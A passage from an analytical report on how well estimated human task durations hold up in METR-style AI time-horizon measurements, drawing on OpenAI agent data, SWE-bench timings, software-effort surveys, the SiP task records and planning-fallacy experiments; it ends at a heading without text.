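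The meaning of an hour also differs between kinds of work. A person who monitors a training run for four hours may check it for a few minutes at a time and do other work in between, so one estimator could count four hours and another 20 minutes. The choice would move many of the agents' easiest successes from one duration band to another. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

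The mix of tasks can also change the success rate, even if the agents don't improve. Suppose a band contains only these two kinds of work and the agents' rates stay at 79% and 25%. The overall success rate is 41% if monitoring makes up 30% of the tasks, and 52% if it makes up half. OpenAI similarly cautioned in its November report that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from March to October doesn't measure a gain in capability alone.

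### Whether OpenAI's hours match METR's

The writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI systems can do in practice. He calculates that systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's internal work, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The equivalent for Google, which published a similar chart for a single period, is about nine minutes. The horizons he expects from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

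The METR figure in this comparison is an extrapolation. Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks, and uses the rule that METR's 80% horizon doubles with about every five points. His ratio of 33 and his OpenAI figure of 16 minutes imply a METR horizon of almost nine hours. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Later systems may well have longer horizons, but the ratio of 33 depends on the rule continuing to hold for them.

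The two sets of hours may also refer to different workers. METR's hours are for a newcomer, but OpenAI's may be for one of its own researchers, who knows the code and the systems and would finish the same task much faster. Naam acknowledges this and says the difference could be up to tenfold. Dividing his ratios by ten leaves a gap of three to four times. In METR's repository experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and dividing the OpenAI ratio of 33 by that range leaves a gap of about two to seven times. If OpenAI's estimates already assume a newcomer, the whole gap remains.

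Some of the remaining gap is probably a real difference in performance. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or depend on information the agent can't get. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 factors that make work "messy", such as limited resources and a changing environment, and found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length. OpenAI's tasks could therefore produce a shorter horizon than METR's even if the same baseliners had timed both.

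Naam's second claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, would predict. A constant difference between the two imagined workers can't explain this slow growth, because it would cancel out when one month is compared with another.

The choice of 80% matters much more here. OpenAI's published figures for March and October allow a rough calculation. If each band counts as a single task length at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's logistic curve can pass exactly through the two success rates for each month. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

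The results differ because the October curve is flatter. The agents' odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones, so task length made less difference than before. A flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. METR (2026) has warned of a similar effect in its own results, where the fitted curve has only two parameters, so better performance on tasks that a system rarely completes can lower that system's 80% horizon. The 16 minutes calculated here is also far below the two bands, which start at two hours, so its match with Naam's adjusted figure is weak confirmation.

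On this rough calculation, OpenAI's data show slow growth in the 80% horizon and growth in the 50% horizon within the range METR found across its domains in 2025. Both results depend on a two-hour task in March being like a two-hour task in October. Success within each band rose more slowly than ability if researchers gave the agents harder work as they improved, and faster if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent. Timing a few researchers on samples of the delegated tasks from each month would show whether the estimated hours had drifted, but it would not remove the effect of choosing different tasks.

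## Estimates checked against timed attempts at the same benchmark tasks

The most direct check on an estimated duration is to time someone on the task. Kwa and colleagues timed METR contractors on a few issues from SWE-bench Verified, whose bug fixes developers had sorted by judgement into four time bands. The contractors took about as long as estimated on the longer issues and much longer than estimated on the short ones. The developers may have misjudged the easy fixes, but the discrepancy could also come from how the issues were grouped, or from a difference between the engineer the developers imagined and the contractors.

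### Six issues from SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues collected seven baselines on six issues. Four issues, which they drew at random from those estimated at under 15 minutes, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two came from the one-to-four-hour band and took between two and three hours. They don't state how many people made the attempts or which issue had two baselines. They collected no baselines for the band from 15 minutes to an hour or for the longest band, which has only three issues.

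| Band | Length METR assigned | Issues timed | Average baseline | Actual-to-estimate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 4 | 32.9 minutes | 8.4 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | None | None | None |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 2 | 131.6 minutes | 1.1 |
| More than 4 hours | 480 minutes | None | None | None |

The ratio of 8.4 is an unfair measure of the developers' error, because they chose "under 15 minutes" and the 3.9-minute figure depends on METR's assumption that this band starts at one minute. If the band started at five minutes, the ratio would be 3.8. But the average baseline is 2.2 times as long as even the band's upper limit of 15 minutes, and three of the four attempts took longer than that limit.

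The four times differ by up to a factor of ten, so they give only a rough average. If times in this band are log-normal, the 95% confidence interval for their geometric mean is about 6 minutes to 3 hours. The whole interval is above METR's figure of 3.9 minutes, so that figure is very probably too short for contractors. But the interval includes values under 15 minutes, so four attempts can't show that the band itself is wrong for a typical issue.

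Some of the spread comes from differences between people. METR wrote in a later note on the limits of its method that using ordinary means instead of geometric means would raise its average baseline times by about 25%. If times are log-normal, a gap of that size implies that only about two thirds of people finish within a factor of two of the median. A single attempt is therefore a poor measure of an issue's length, and at least five of these six issues had only one attempt.

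### Whether the short issues explain the 70-day doubling time

The doubling time was 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's own suite. Kwa and colleagues suspect that underestimates on the easiest issues explain the shorter time on SWE-bench Verified. The two timed bands allow a rough test of whether those underestimates are large enough to do so.

Between these bands, the assigned length rises about 31-fold, from 3.9 to 120 minutes, but the average baseline time rises fourfold, from 32.9 to 131.6 minutes. If contractors' times on all the issues follow a straight line through these two points, with both axes logarithmic, each doubling of the assigned length adds only 32% to the contractor's time. A horizon that doubles every 70 days when measured in assigned lengths would then take about 173 days to double when measured in contractor time.

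The error is therefore more than large enough to bring the doubling time to 143 days. An average of 25 minutes on the easy issues, instead of 32.9, would be enough.

The horizons of individual AI systems give some further support. With the assigned task lengths, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's suite. OpenAI's later o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively. Converting the SWE-bench horizons along the same line gives about 18 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 93 for o1, both between two and three times the METR figure. Three of the other four systems that Kwa and colleagues compared also fall in that range, while GPT-4o's converted horizon is about four times its METR figure. Across the six systems, the conversion reduces the variation in the ratio between the two benchmarks' horizons from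 tenfold to about twofold.

This calculation depends heavily on issues in the 15-minute to one-hour band, which nobody timed. On the straight line, they would take contractors about 75 minutes. If they take 30 minutes, as METR assumed, they take no more time than the easy issues and the line is wrong. The horizons of the weakest systems are also extrapolations, since METR assigned no issue a length below 3.9 minutes. Newer systems may also have improved faster on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, perhaps because developers trained them on similar public code. That would shorten the doubling time even if every estimate were right.

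### Regression to the mean

Even unbiased estimates can appear too low on short tasks and too high on long ones if an analyst groups the tasks by estimate, an effect called regression to the mean. The group with the lowest estimates includes some tasks that are short and some longer ones that the estimator happened to underestimate. Short tasks that the estimator overestimated are in a higher group. The tasks in the lowest group will therefore take longer than estimated on average, and those in the highest group will take less time than estimated.

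Suppose the median task takes 60 minutes and the natural logarithms of the true times have a standard deviation of 1.0, so about two thirds of tasks take between 22 and 163 minutes. Suppose also that the estimator's errors are independent of the true times and, on the same logarithmic scale, average zero with a standard deviation of 0.7, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of two of the true time.

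The variance of the logged estimates is 1.0² + 0.7² = 1.49. Real differences between tasks account for 1.00 of this, or 67%, and errors account for the rest. On the logarithmic scale, the typical true time for a given estimate is therefore only 67% of the way from the median to the estimate:

typical true time = 60 × (estimate / 60)^0.67

For tasks estimated at 15 minutes, this gives an actual time of about 24 minutes, or 1.6 times the estimate. For tasks estimated at four hours, it gives about 2.5 hours, or 0.63 times the estimate. The estimator is unbiased at every task length. For example, estimates for tasks that really take 15 minutes are centred on 15 minutes, and the same holds for four-hour tasks. But an analyst who sorted the tasks by estimate would wrongly conclude that the estimator was too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones.

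A cautious estimator can produce the opposite illusion. If she allows for her own errors by moving each estimate towards the length of a typical task, her estimates will be right on average when an analyst groups the tasks by estimate, but too high for short tasks and too low for long ones when the analyst groups them by true time.

METR chose its issues from the developers' bands, so regression to the mean probably explains part of the difference between 8.4 and 1.1, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The errors in the developers' estimates would need a standard deviation about 1.2 times that of the true times to produce the whole difference. Estimates that poor would be less accurate than giving every issue the same estimate.

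The overall level of the ratios also counts against this explanation. With unbiased estimates, the ratio should pass through 1 at the median issue. A line through the two timed bands reaches 1 at about 140 minutes. If the estimates were spread symmetrically around 140 minutes on a logarithmic scale, as many issues would be below 82 minutes as above four hours. Only three issues are above four hours, but METR drew four from the under-15-minute band alone. Two issues are too few to locate the crossing point precisely, but these figures suggest that the assigned lengths are too low overall for contractors.

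### The engineer the developers imagined

The developers estimated times for an engineer who already knew the code, but METR's contractors were new to it. A newcomer has to find the relevant files and learn how the project runs its tests, however small the fix is. This adds a similar number of minutes to every issue, so it increases the time for short issues by a much larger proportion.

A fixed 29 minutes of extra time per issue would fit the data fairly well. Added to METR's assigned lengths, it gives 32.9 minutes for the easy issues, which equals their average baseline, and 149 minutes for the longer ones, which is 13% above theirs. In that case, the developers' estimates could have been right for the engineer they had in mind but still wrong as predictions of a contractor's time. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers also showed that familiarity with the codebase matters.

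The right correction depends on the cause. If newcomers need a fixed amount of extra time, an analyst should add about half an hour to every estimate. If the cause is regression to the mean, the analyst should move every estimate towards the typical task duration. If the developers underestimated tasks of every length by the same proportion, the analyst should multiply all the estimates by one number, but that bias would not by itself make the ratios in the two bands so different.

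The choice between these corrections matters most for long tasks. For an issue that METR assigned eight hours, adding 29 minutes gives about 8.5 hours, while the straight line through the two timed bands gives less than four. The six timed issues aren't enough to tell which is closer, but several baselines on each of the three issues in the longest band would help.

### Data that would separate the explanations

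Having two people estimate each task independently would remove most of the effect of regression to the mean. The analyst would sort the tasks by the first person's estimates and compare the second person's estimates with the measured times. In the worked example, tasks that the first person estimates at 15 minutes take about 24, and the second person's estimates for them also centre on 24. The apparent bias disappears because the second person's errors did not affect the sorting. Some of it would remain if both people made the same mistakes, for instance because a short description made a hard bug look easy.

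Sorting by measured time instead of by estimate is only a partial solution, because measured times also contain errors. The group with the longest measured times will include tasks that happened to get a slow baseliner, and the estimates for those tasks will look too low. If each task had at least two baselines, the analyst could sort by one and calculate the ratio from the other.

To find out how much the imagined engineer matters, METR could time two groups on the same issues, one new to the code and the other given a few hours with it beforehand. If only the second group's times matched the estimates, the developers would have estimated correctly for the engineer they imagined. If both groups took longer than estimated, even after the analyst removed the effect of sorting, the developers would have a real bias toward underestimating.

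Estimators should also give numbers instead of bands, so that the measured bias doesn't depend on the value an analyst assigns to each band. They should record their estimates before anyone attempts the task.

Six issues are far too few for such a study. Suppose the errors in the estimates and the differences between baseliners each have a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. With one successful baseline per task, measuring the typical ratio to within a factor of 1.25, with 95% confidence, would take about 75 tasks in each range of lengths. For eight-hour tasks, that would be 600 hours of work even if every attempt succeeded. The more than 800 baselines that Kwa and colleagues used took 2,529 hours in total.

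### Evidence from METR's own suites

It is not established how well advance estimates agreed with later baselines on HCAST or TH2, though METR's task data contain some material for a comparison. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and report that 29% of them, or about 66, have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR counted 26 tasks of eight hours or more that had no baseline. If both counts use the same definition, about 40 of the estimates are for shorter tasks.

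METR used expert estimates for tasks where it could not get timings or judged them invalid, for example because too few people had succeeded. Some of these tasks may therefore have one or two successful times that METR did not use. Comparing those times with the expert estimates would take little work, but it would be a weak check if the experts had seen the times before making their estimates.

Researchers can check the estimates indirectly, without new baselines, by using the results of AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a statistical model that infers each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 AI systems. In the model, difficulty depends on the task's listed human time, its family and a task-specific deviation. If METR's experts had set durations too low, tasks with estimated times should be harder for AI systems than tasks with measured times of the same listed length.

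Such a gap could appear even if the estimates were not too low. METR may lack baselines for these tasks because the tasks need an unusual idea or rare expertise, which could also make them hard for AI systems without adding much working time. Finding no gap would slightly increase confidence in the estimates.

The check would also miss errors on short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though it rises fairly steadily outside that range. So a task listed at 4 minutes that actually takes 30 would not stand out, and METR found an error of that size on the easy SWE-bench issues. The check should work better on tasks of several hours, where METR has fewer baselines.

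### Why agreement on timed tasks may not carry over

METR's expert estimates could be wrong for tasks without a baseline even if they were accurate for every task with one, because the tasks without baselines are not a random sample. They tend to be longer and harder, and some have no measured time because the people who tried them failed.

Suppose an expert estimates that each task in a set takes eight hours. The true times are log-normal around eight hours, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, so the estimates are right on average. For simplicity, assume that people succeed at every task that takes less than the eight hours METR pays for and fail at the rest. METR then gets baselines for half of the tasks, with a geometric mean of about 4.6 hours. The other half, which nobody finishes, would take about 14 hours.

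The tasks with baselines have a typical ratio of 0.57, so the expert appears to have overestimated. If METR applied that ratio to the tasks without baselines, it would reduce their estimates to 4.6 hours, about a third of the tasks' true length. The correction would make accurate estimates worse on average, and the estimates for the longest tasks would be the least accurate. In practice, tasks don't divide this sharply, because people also fail short tasks and sometimes finish long ones unusually fast, but the error would be in the same direction.

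Agreement between estimates and measured times can also be misleading if stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that this may have happened at METR, and asks METR for the data to test it. The measured times on hard tasks would then be too short compared with those on easy ones. An expert who correctly predicted how long an average baseliner would take on a hard task would appear to overestimate the time, and one who matched the measured time would be underestimating it.

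METR leaves failed attempts out of its task times. Including them makes the times longer, and in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis it raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An estimate can therefore closely match METR's measured time and still be well below the time a typical skilled person would need to finish.

Failed attempts could provide a partial check on tasks that nobody completed under baseline conditions. If a person works steadily for seven hours on a task estimated at four and still has much to do, the estimate is probably too low for that person. An attempt that ends after 20 minutes is much weaker evidence. Reviewers could use METR's screen recordings to separate people who ran out of time from those who gave up or lacked expertise. This would show which estimates are too low, but rarely which are too high.

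An unbiased check would need to pay people to attempt a random sample of the tasks without baselines, with enough time for most of them to finish. In its note on the limits of its method, METR draws on a point by staff member Tom Cunningham to warn that a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks could have led it to misjudge how much AI progress sped up in 2025.

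## Estimates and actual times in records of software work

Hardly anyone has timed a benchmark task after estimating it, but software companies have for decades recorded both estimates and actual working hours, which they need for billing clients and planning releases. Most published figures are for whole projects, which occupy a team for months. A few are for single tasks, such as fixing a bug, which usually take one developer a few hours and are much more like benchmark tasks.

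On average, software projects take about a third more effort than estimated. At one company that recorded about ten thousand tasks, however, the median task took as long as its developer had estimated.

### Whole projects

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) examined ten surveys published since 1984. It concluded that 60% to 80% of projects exceed their budget or schedule, and that the average overrun in effort and cost is 30% to 40%, an actual-to-estimate ratio of 1.3 to 1.4. In the two surveys that counted projects finishing under budget, only 10% and 14% did, so most of the errors are underestimates. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, an IEEE Software article reprinted by InfoQ, also gives an average overrun of about 30% and adds that accuracy has changed little since the 1980s.

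These averages come from weak samples. None of the ten surveys used random samples, and the known response rates range from 22.5% to 51.4%. Many of the surveys relied on managers to report their own overruns, and Moløkken and Jørgensen suspect that managers understate them.

The Standish Group, a consultancy, reported a much larger overrun in 1994, which the review gives as 89%. Standish refused to explain how it had chosen its projects, calling this a business secret. Its questionnaire apparently offered "less than 20% overrun" as the only answer for a project that finished under its estimate. Jørgensen and Moløkken give the same report's figure as 189% in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns* and argue that there are reasons to doubt it. The two numbers probably describe the same result, since a project that costs 189% of its estimate has overrun by 89%.

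A few projects with very large overruns can also raise the average. *Efficient Indicators to Evaluate the Status of Software Development Effort Estimation* (Khatibi and Ibrahim, 2012) cites a survey in which the mean effort overrun was 44% and the median was 21%. The typical project may therefore overrun its estimate by less than the usual 30% to 40%, although one of the ten older surveys found a median of 34%.

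It isn't clear whether larger projects overrun more. In a Dutch survey, 55% of projects of more than 200 person-months overran by more than 10%, compared with 28% of all projects, but an American survey found overruns equally common at every size. If overruns grow with project size, figures from projects are a poor guide to overruns on tasks that take a few hours.

### Expert judgement and formal models

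Most of these estimates, like METR's, are people's judgement. *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation* (Trendowicz, Münch and Jeffery, 2008) reports that 60% to 85% of software projects rely on expert estimates alone. The main alternative is a formula fitted to past projects. The best known is COCOMO, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. Its simplest form estimates effort as a × KLOC^b, where KLOC is the program's length in thousands of lines of code, and a and b come from earlier projects. Later versions adjust the result for staff experience, product complexity and other attributes.

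Moløkken and Jørgensen found no evidence that formal estimation models are more accurate than experts. In the Dutch survey, projects that used one common formal method had larger overruns than other projects, and in a Canadian survey the most accurate estimates came from expert opinion and comparison with similar projects. Neither result is a fair test, because companies may use models mainly for their hardest projects. Jørgensen's 2004 review of expert estimation compared the two approaches more directly and, according to *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016), found no clear case that experts are better either.

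Menzies and colleagues, who include Boehm, defend the models. They point out that NASA and much of the aerospace industry use them, and that experts often generalise from their first few projects and rarely revise their beliefs afterwards. They trace COCOMO to 1976, when a manager at the American company TRW complained to Boehm that he had just signed several proposals with software budgets of more than $50 million, and nobody could explain why the figure was not $30 million or $100 million. An early model built with TRW's data and experts came within 30% of the actual effort on all but one of 20 projects, though its builders may already have known some of those results.

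Their experiments support a narrower claim, that no newer method they tried beat Boehm's model from 2000 on four sets of projects dating from 1970 to 2010. The comparison did not include experts. They also say that estimating a single task is different from, and simpler than, estimating a large project at the start. Even if models do estimate projects more accurately than experts, METR could not use COCOMO as it stands, because a two-line bug fix can take ten minutes or a day.

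### Ten thousand tasks at one company

The best records of single tasks come from Software in Partnership (SiP), a company that wrote insurance software. Stephen Cullum, who ran SiP, and the analyst Derek Jones published its data and discuss it in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019). Between 2004 and 2014, 22 people at SiP made 10,266 task estimates. A developer read the requirements and gave the client an estimate in hours. Once the client approved the estimate, the company's software locked it, and the developers then entered the hours they worked. About 86% of the tasks had a single developer, who also made the estimate.

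Jones fitted a line to the logarithms of the estimates and recorded times:

actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

The estimates alone explain more than 70% of the variance in the logged times. On average, tasks estimated at less than about two hours took slightly longer than estimated, and longer tasks took less time. The fitted line gives about six hours for a task estimated at seven hours, SiP's working day, and about 24 hours for one estimated at 35 hours, a working week.

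Part of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. Sorting the same tasks by recorded time instead of by estimate would reverse it, making the longest tasks look underestimated. The slopes of the two regressions, time on estimate and estimate on time, multiply to give the share of variance explained. If that share is 0.70, the second slope is 0.70 / 0.87, or about 0.8, so tasks that took ten times as long had estimates only about 6.3 times as high. SiP's data therefore don't show that developers are pessimistic about long tasks.

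The spread is easier to interpret. Jones also fitted lines for the quartiles, which give the following ranges.

| Estimate | A quarter of tasks took less than | Median | A quarter of tasks took more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 7 hours | 4.1 hours | 7 hours | 9.4 hours |
| 35 hours | 16 hours | 35 hours | 55 hours |

If actual times are roughly log-normal, the range for a seven-hour estimate corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 in the natural log of time. About a third of such tasks would then miss their estimate by more than a factor of 1.8 in either direction. For a week's work, the standard deviation is about 0.9 and the factor about 2.5. These developers knew their own code and speed, and many had estimated hundreds of tasks.

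By Cullum's rough count, about 30% of tasks took longer than estimated and the other 70% took the estimated time or less. If the median also equals the estimate, then at least a fifth of tasks must have a recorded time equal to the estimate, or very close to it. The recorded time equals the estimate in four of the first five records that Jones and Cullum print, and in two of those four both are 0.7 hours. So many exact matches are unlikely to come from good judgement alone. Staff usually entered their hours at the end of the day, without a timer, and had to account for seven hours in total, so some may have entered the estimate as the actual time.

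Other entries are plainly wrong in the opposite direction. One developer kept a recurring task, estimated at 14 hours, open and logged all later work of the same kind under it, until the total reached 112.64 hours. Such entries make the overrun look larger even though nobody misjudged a task.

The estimates cluster on a few round numbers. Six values account for 54% of them, and the peaks at 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 hours are whole numbers of seven-hour working days. Very few tasks have an estimate of six hours, although many have five or seven. Rounding six hours to seven adds an error of 17%, which is small compared with the spread in the table. Jones found that estimates in whole days and estimates in round numbers of hours, such as 10 and 20, had nearly the same relationship to actual times.

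Some people consistently overestimated or underestimated. One developer, a junior in their first programming job, always overestimated. The two worst underestimators worked in client management and sales, and Cullum thinks their estimates were poor because they were not covered by SiP's weekly reviews, where developers had to explain their misses. Jones's model explained 77% of the variance after the project, the people and the team size were added, only a few percentage points more than the estimates alone. Most of the error therefore varies from task to task, so a correction for each estimator would not remove it.

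Jones expected accuracy to improve with practice but found no clear sign that it did. Cullum's explanation is that the developers were learning to please clients instead. After some angry meetings with clients, they began adding 5% to 20% to the time they thought a task would take, so that they would deliver early rather than late. Because SiP's recorded estimates were partly promises, the company's median ratio of 1 is weaker evidence of good judgement.

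### How accurate tasks can add up to late projects

SiP's figures also suggest why a project can overrun even when its tasks have good estimates. Tasks estimated at one hour had a median time of one hour but a mean of 1.36, because a few took far longer. A project of 100 such tasks would take about 136 hours, 36% over the estimate. At SiP, longer tasks offset this effect, since those estimated at 100 hours took 63 on average. Projects may also overrun because developers leave tasks out of the plan.

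A project's total effort depends on the arithmetic mean time of its tasks, but METR's task lengths are geometric means, which give less weight to very slow attempts. So multiplying a researcher's estimate of a benchmark task by 1.3 or 1.4, based on the project surveys, would correct for an error that the estimate may not contain.

### METR's developer trial

Unlike SiP's estimates, which went to clients, those in a 2025 METR trial had no commercial use, and METR recorded them before the work began. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tested whether AI tools speed up programmers. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real issues to work on, splitting any that would take more than two hours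 where possible, and forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI tools. After the forecasts, METR randomly assigned each issue, with equal probability, to allow or prohibit AI use.

The developers completed 246 issues and reported their own working time, which averaged 2.0 hours per issue. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Even after the trial, they believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. METR (2026) gives a similar warning about its May 2026 survey of AI use, saying that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

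The forecasts for work without AI matter most for task lengths. They averaged 106 minutes for the 110 issues that developers then did without AI. The overall mean recorded time was 2.0 hours and the raw difference between the two groups was 34%, so recorded times must have averaged about 100 minutes without AI and 135 with it. The ratio of recorded to forecast time was therefore about 0.95 without AI. On the issues where developers could use AI, they had forecast an average of 87 minutes with its help, so the ratio was about 1.55.

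People who knew their code well thus estimated familiar work with almost no average bias, but their estimates were badly wrong when they had to account for a tool most of them had used much less. Someone estimating how long a stranger will take on an unfamiliar task also has to account for conditions outside their own experience, so the larger error may be more relevant to such estimates.

Individual forecasts were much less reliable than the average. The correlation between forecast and recorded time was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, so forecasts account for about 35% to 41% of the variation in minutes. The share was much higher at SiP, where tasks ranged from under an hour to hundreds of hours and were therefore easier to rank.

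The near-perfect average has two weaknesses. First, the developers both made the forecasts and reported the times, so they could have worked towards their own forecasts. On the same issues, screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and reported times gave 24%. This shows that reporting did not favour one group, but the forecasts could still have influenced the developers. Second, the developers dropped 24 issues on purpose, 11 of them because the work turned out to be too hard. If each of those 11 had taken ten hours, the average time for all issues would have been about 20 minutes higher.

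METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger, so the slowdown of early 2025 no longer describes current tools. The earlier finding that the developers' forecasts were wrong at the time still stands.

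The follow-up study gives reasons to distrust its sample of tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The original trial probably had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes submitting neat, well-defined tasks and keeping back important or daunting ones. Developers probably forecast neat tasks more accurately than the rest of their work.

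The follow-up also showed that working time is becoming hard to record. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, and could not easily say how long either had taken. Older records such as SiP's may be better evidence of human working times than anything companies collect now.

### Why an overrun is not the same as a misjudgement

In a company, the estimate can change the work. Trendowicz and colleagues write that projects with generous estimates typically expand to use up the planned resources, while teams cut features and quality to fit estimates that were too low. Both effects bring the recorded time closer to the estimate, which hides estimation errors. SiP's developers also worked evenings and weekends to meet a release deadline. If they recorded all those hours, the data still include the overrun, but Cullum does not say that they always did.

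The figure on record may also differ from what the estimator believed. For *Buying time in software development* (2021), Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues observed estimation sessions at a Brazilian company and interviewed 12 people at five companies. When colleagues strongly disagreed with an estimate, or the team leader thought it would be hard to defend, the estimator moved to a more optimistic figure. At other times, people added hours they did not think the task needed, to keep a reserve, finish other work or improve the product. *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, by Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, found that research papers often leave unclear whether an "effort estimate" is the most likely effort, the planned effort or the budget.

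Competition for contracts has the opposite effect, so overruns make firms' judgement look worse than it is. Suppose five firms bid for a project, their estimates are right on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 1.35 of the truth. If the client takes the lowest bid, it will typically be about 30% too low, and the project will overrun by about 42%. With three bidders the overrun is about 29%. Selection alone could therefore produce the whole average overrun in the surveys, even if no firm were too optimistic on average. Matsubara and colleagues cite a manager whose company won contracts only when it had been overoptimistic about the time.

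The surveys don't report how many of their projects went to the lowest bidder, so the size of this effect is unknown. It can't explain all overruns, because companies also estimate their own internal projects. Managers may prefer to approve internal projects that look cheap, which would also select for low estimates.

Changes in scope can make the recorded time longer or shorter than the estimate. If a client asks for three more features, the project will take longer than estimated, even if the estimate was correct for the original plan. Single tasks can grow too. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Some said they had been tempted to do more than the issue required when using AI.

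Asking people afterwards does not settle how much of an overrun came from such changes. In *Reasons for Software Effort Estimation Error*, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold studied estimation errors in one company through interviews, reports on 68 completed projects and statistical analysis. The reasons they found depended on whom they asked and how they collected and analysed the answers.

### What carries over to benchmark tasks

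A researcher who estimates a fixed benchmark task avoids most of these pressures. Nobody awards the task to the lowest estimate, so the bidding effect that economists call the winner's curse is absent. The researcher also has no client, and so no reason to give a low figure to please one or a high figure for protection. Baseliners who don't know the estimate can't work towards it, and METR's bonuses for beating other people's times give them a reason to finish sooner. Everyone is scored the same way, so a baseliner can't drop a feature to save time or gain credit by adding one. Scope can still change if METR edits a task after estimating or timing it, as it did with some tasks in TH1.1.

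The project surveys are therefore weak evidence that METR's estimates are too low. The task records are more relevant. In both, people estimating their own familiar work had a small average error, though individual estimates were often wrong by a factor of about two. METR's estimators are at a disadvantage compared with SiP's developers because they estimate how long a task will take someone else who is new to it, and they don't learn how far off they were if nobody completes a baseline.

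## Experiments on how people predict durations

Experiments can show, as company records can't, how much it matters that a benchmark estimator predicts a stranger's time instead of their own, because the experimenter controls who makes the prediction, what that person knows and what other numbers that person sees. The most famous result, the planning fallacy, comes from people predicting when they would finish their own tasks, so it applies less well to task authors, who estimate how long other people will take.

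### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes it as a confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, even while knowing that the vast majority of similar projects have run late. By this definition, underestimating a task's duration is an example of the fallacy only if the person knows that such predictions usually fail.

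Kahneman and Tversky attributed the error to people relying on singular information, such as a task's steps and likely obstacles, and neglecting distributional information, which is how long similar tasks took. A developer who plans an hour each for reading, coding and testing predicts three hours from singular information. If her last ten similar fixes typically took five hours, that record would give a better forecast, but she may not consult it while planning.

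Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students who were near the end of their honours theses to predict when they would submit them. The 33 who submitted within the next two semesters had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5, an actual-to-estimate ratio of 1.64. Fewer than a third of the students met their own date. When asked to assume that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, the students predicted an average of 48.6 days, still about a week less than the actual average. Their best guesses had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so the guesses were a good guide to which students would finish sooner.

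Buehler and colleagues found the same optimism in ordinary tasks that students planned for the coming week. Schoolwork took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and other jobs, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 instead of 5.0. On average, the students were 74% certain that they would meet their predictions for schoolwork, but they met 37% of them.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. In a third study, students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Plans made up 71% of these thoughts, past experience 7% and possible problems only 3%, which fits Kahneman and Tversky's explanation. But students who finished on time did not mention the past significantly more often than those who finished late.

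All these predictions were of calendar time, which is a poor match for a benchmark that measures working time. A student who expects to finish an essay in six days and takes eleven may have worked exactly the ten hours she planned, but started late. Among students with a deadline for their schoolwork, completion times had a correlation of 0.82 with the deadlines, while predictions had one of only 0.23, so much of the delay probably came from when the students chose to work. A METR baseliner works while the clock runs, so putting the task off doesn't add to the measured time.

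### Predicting someone else's time

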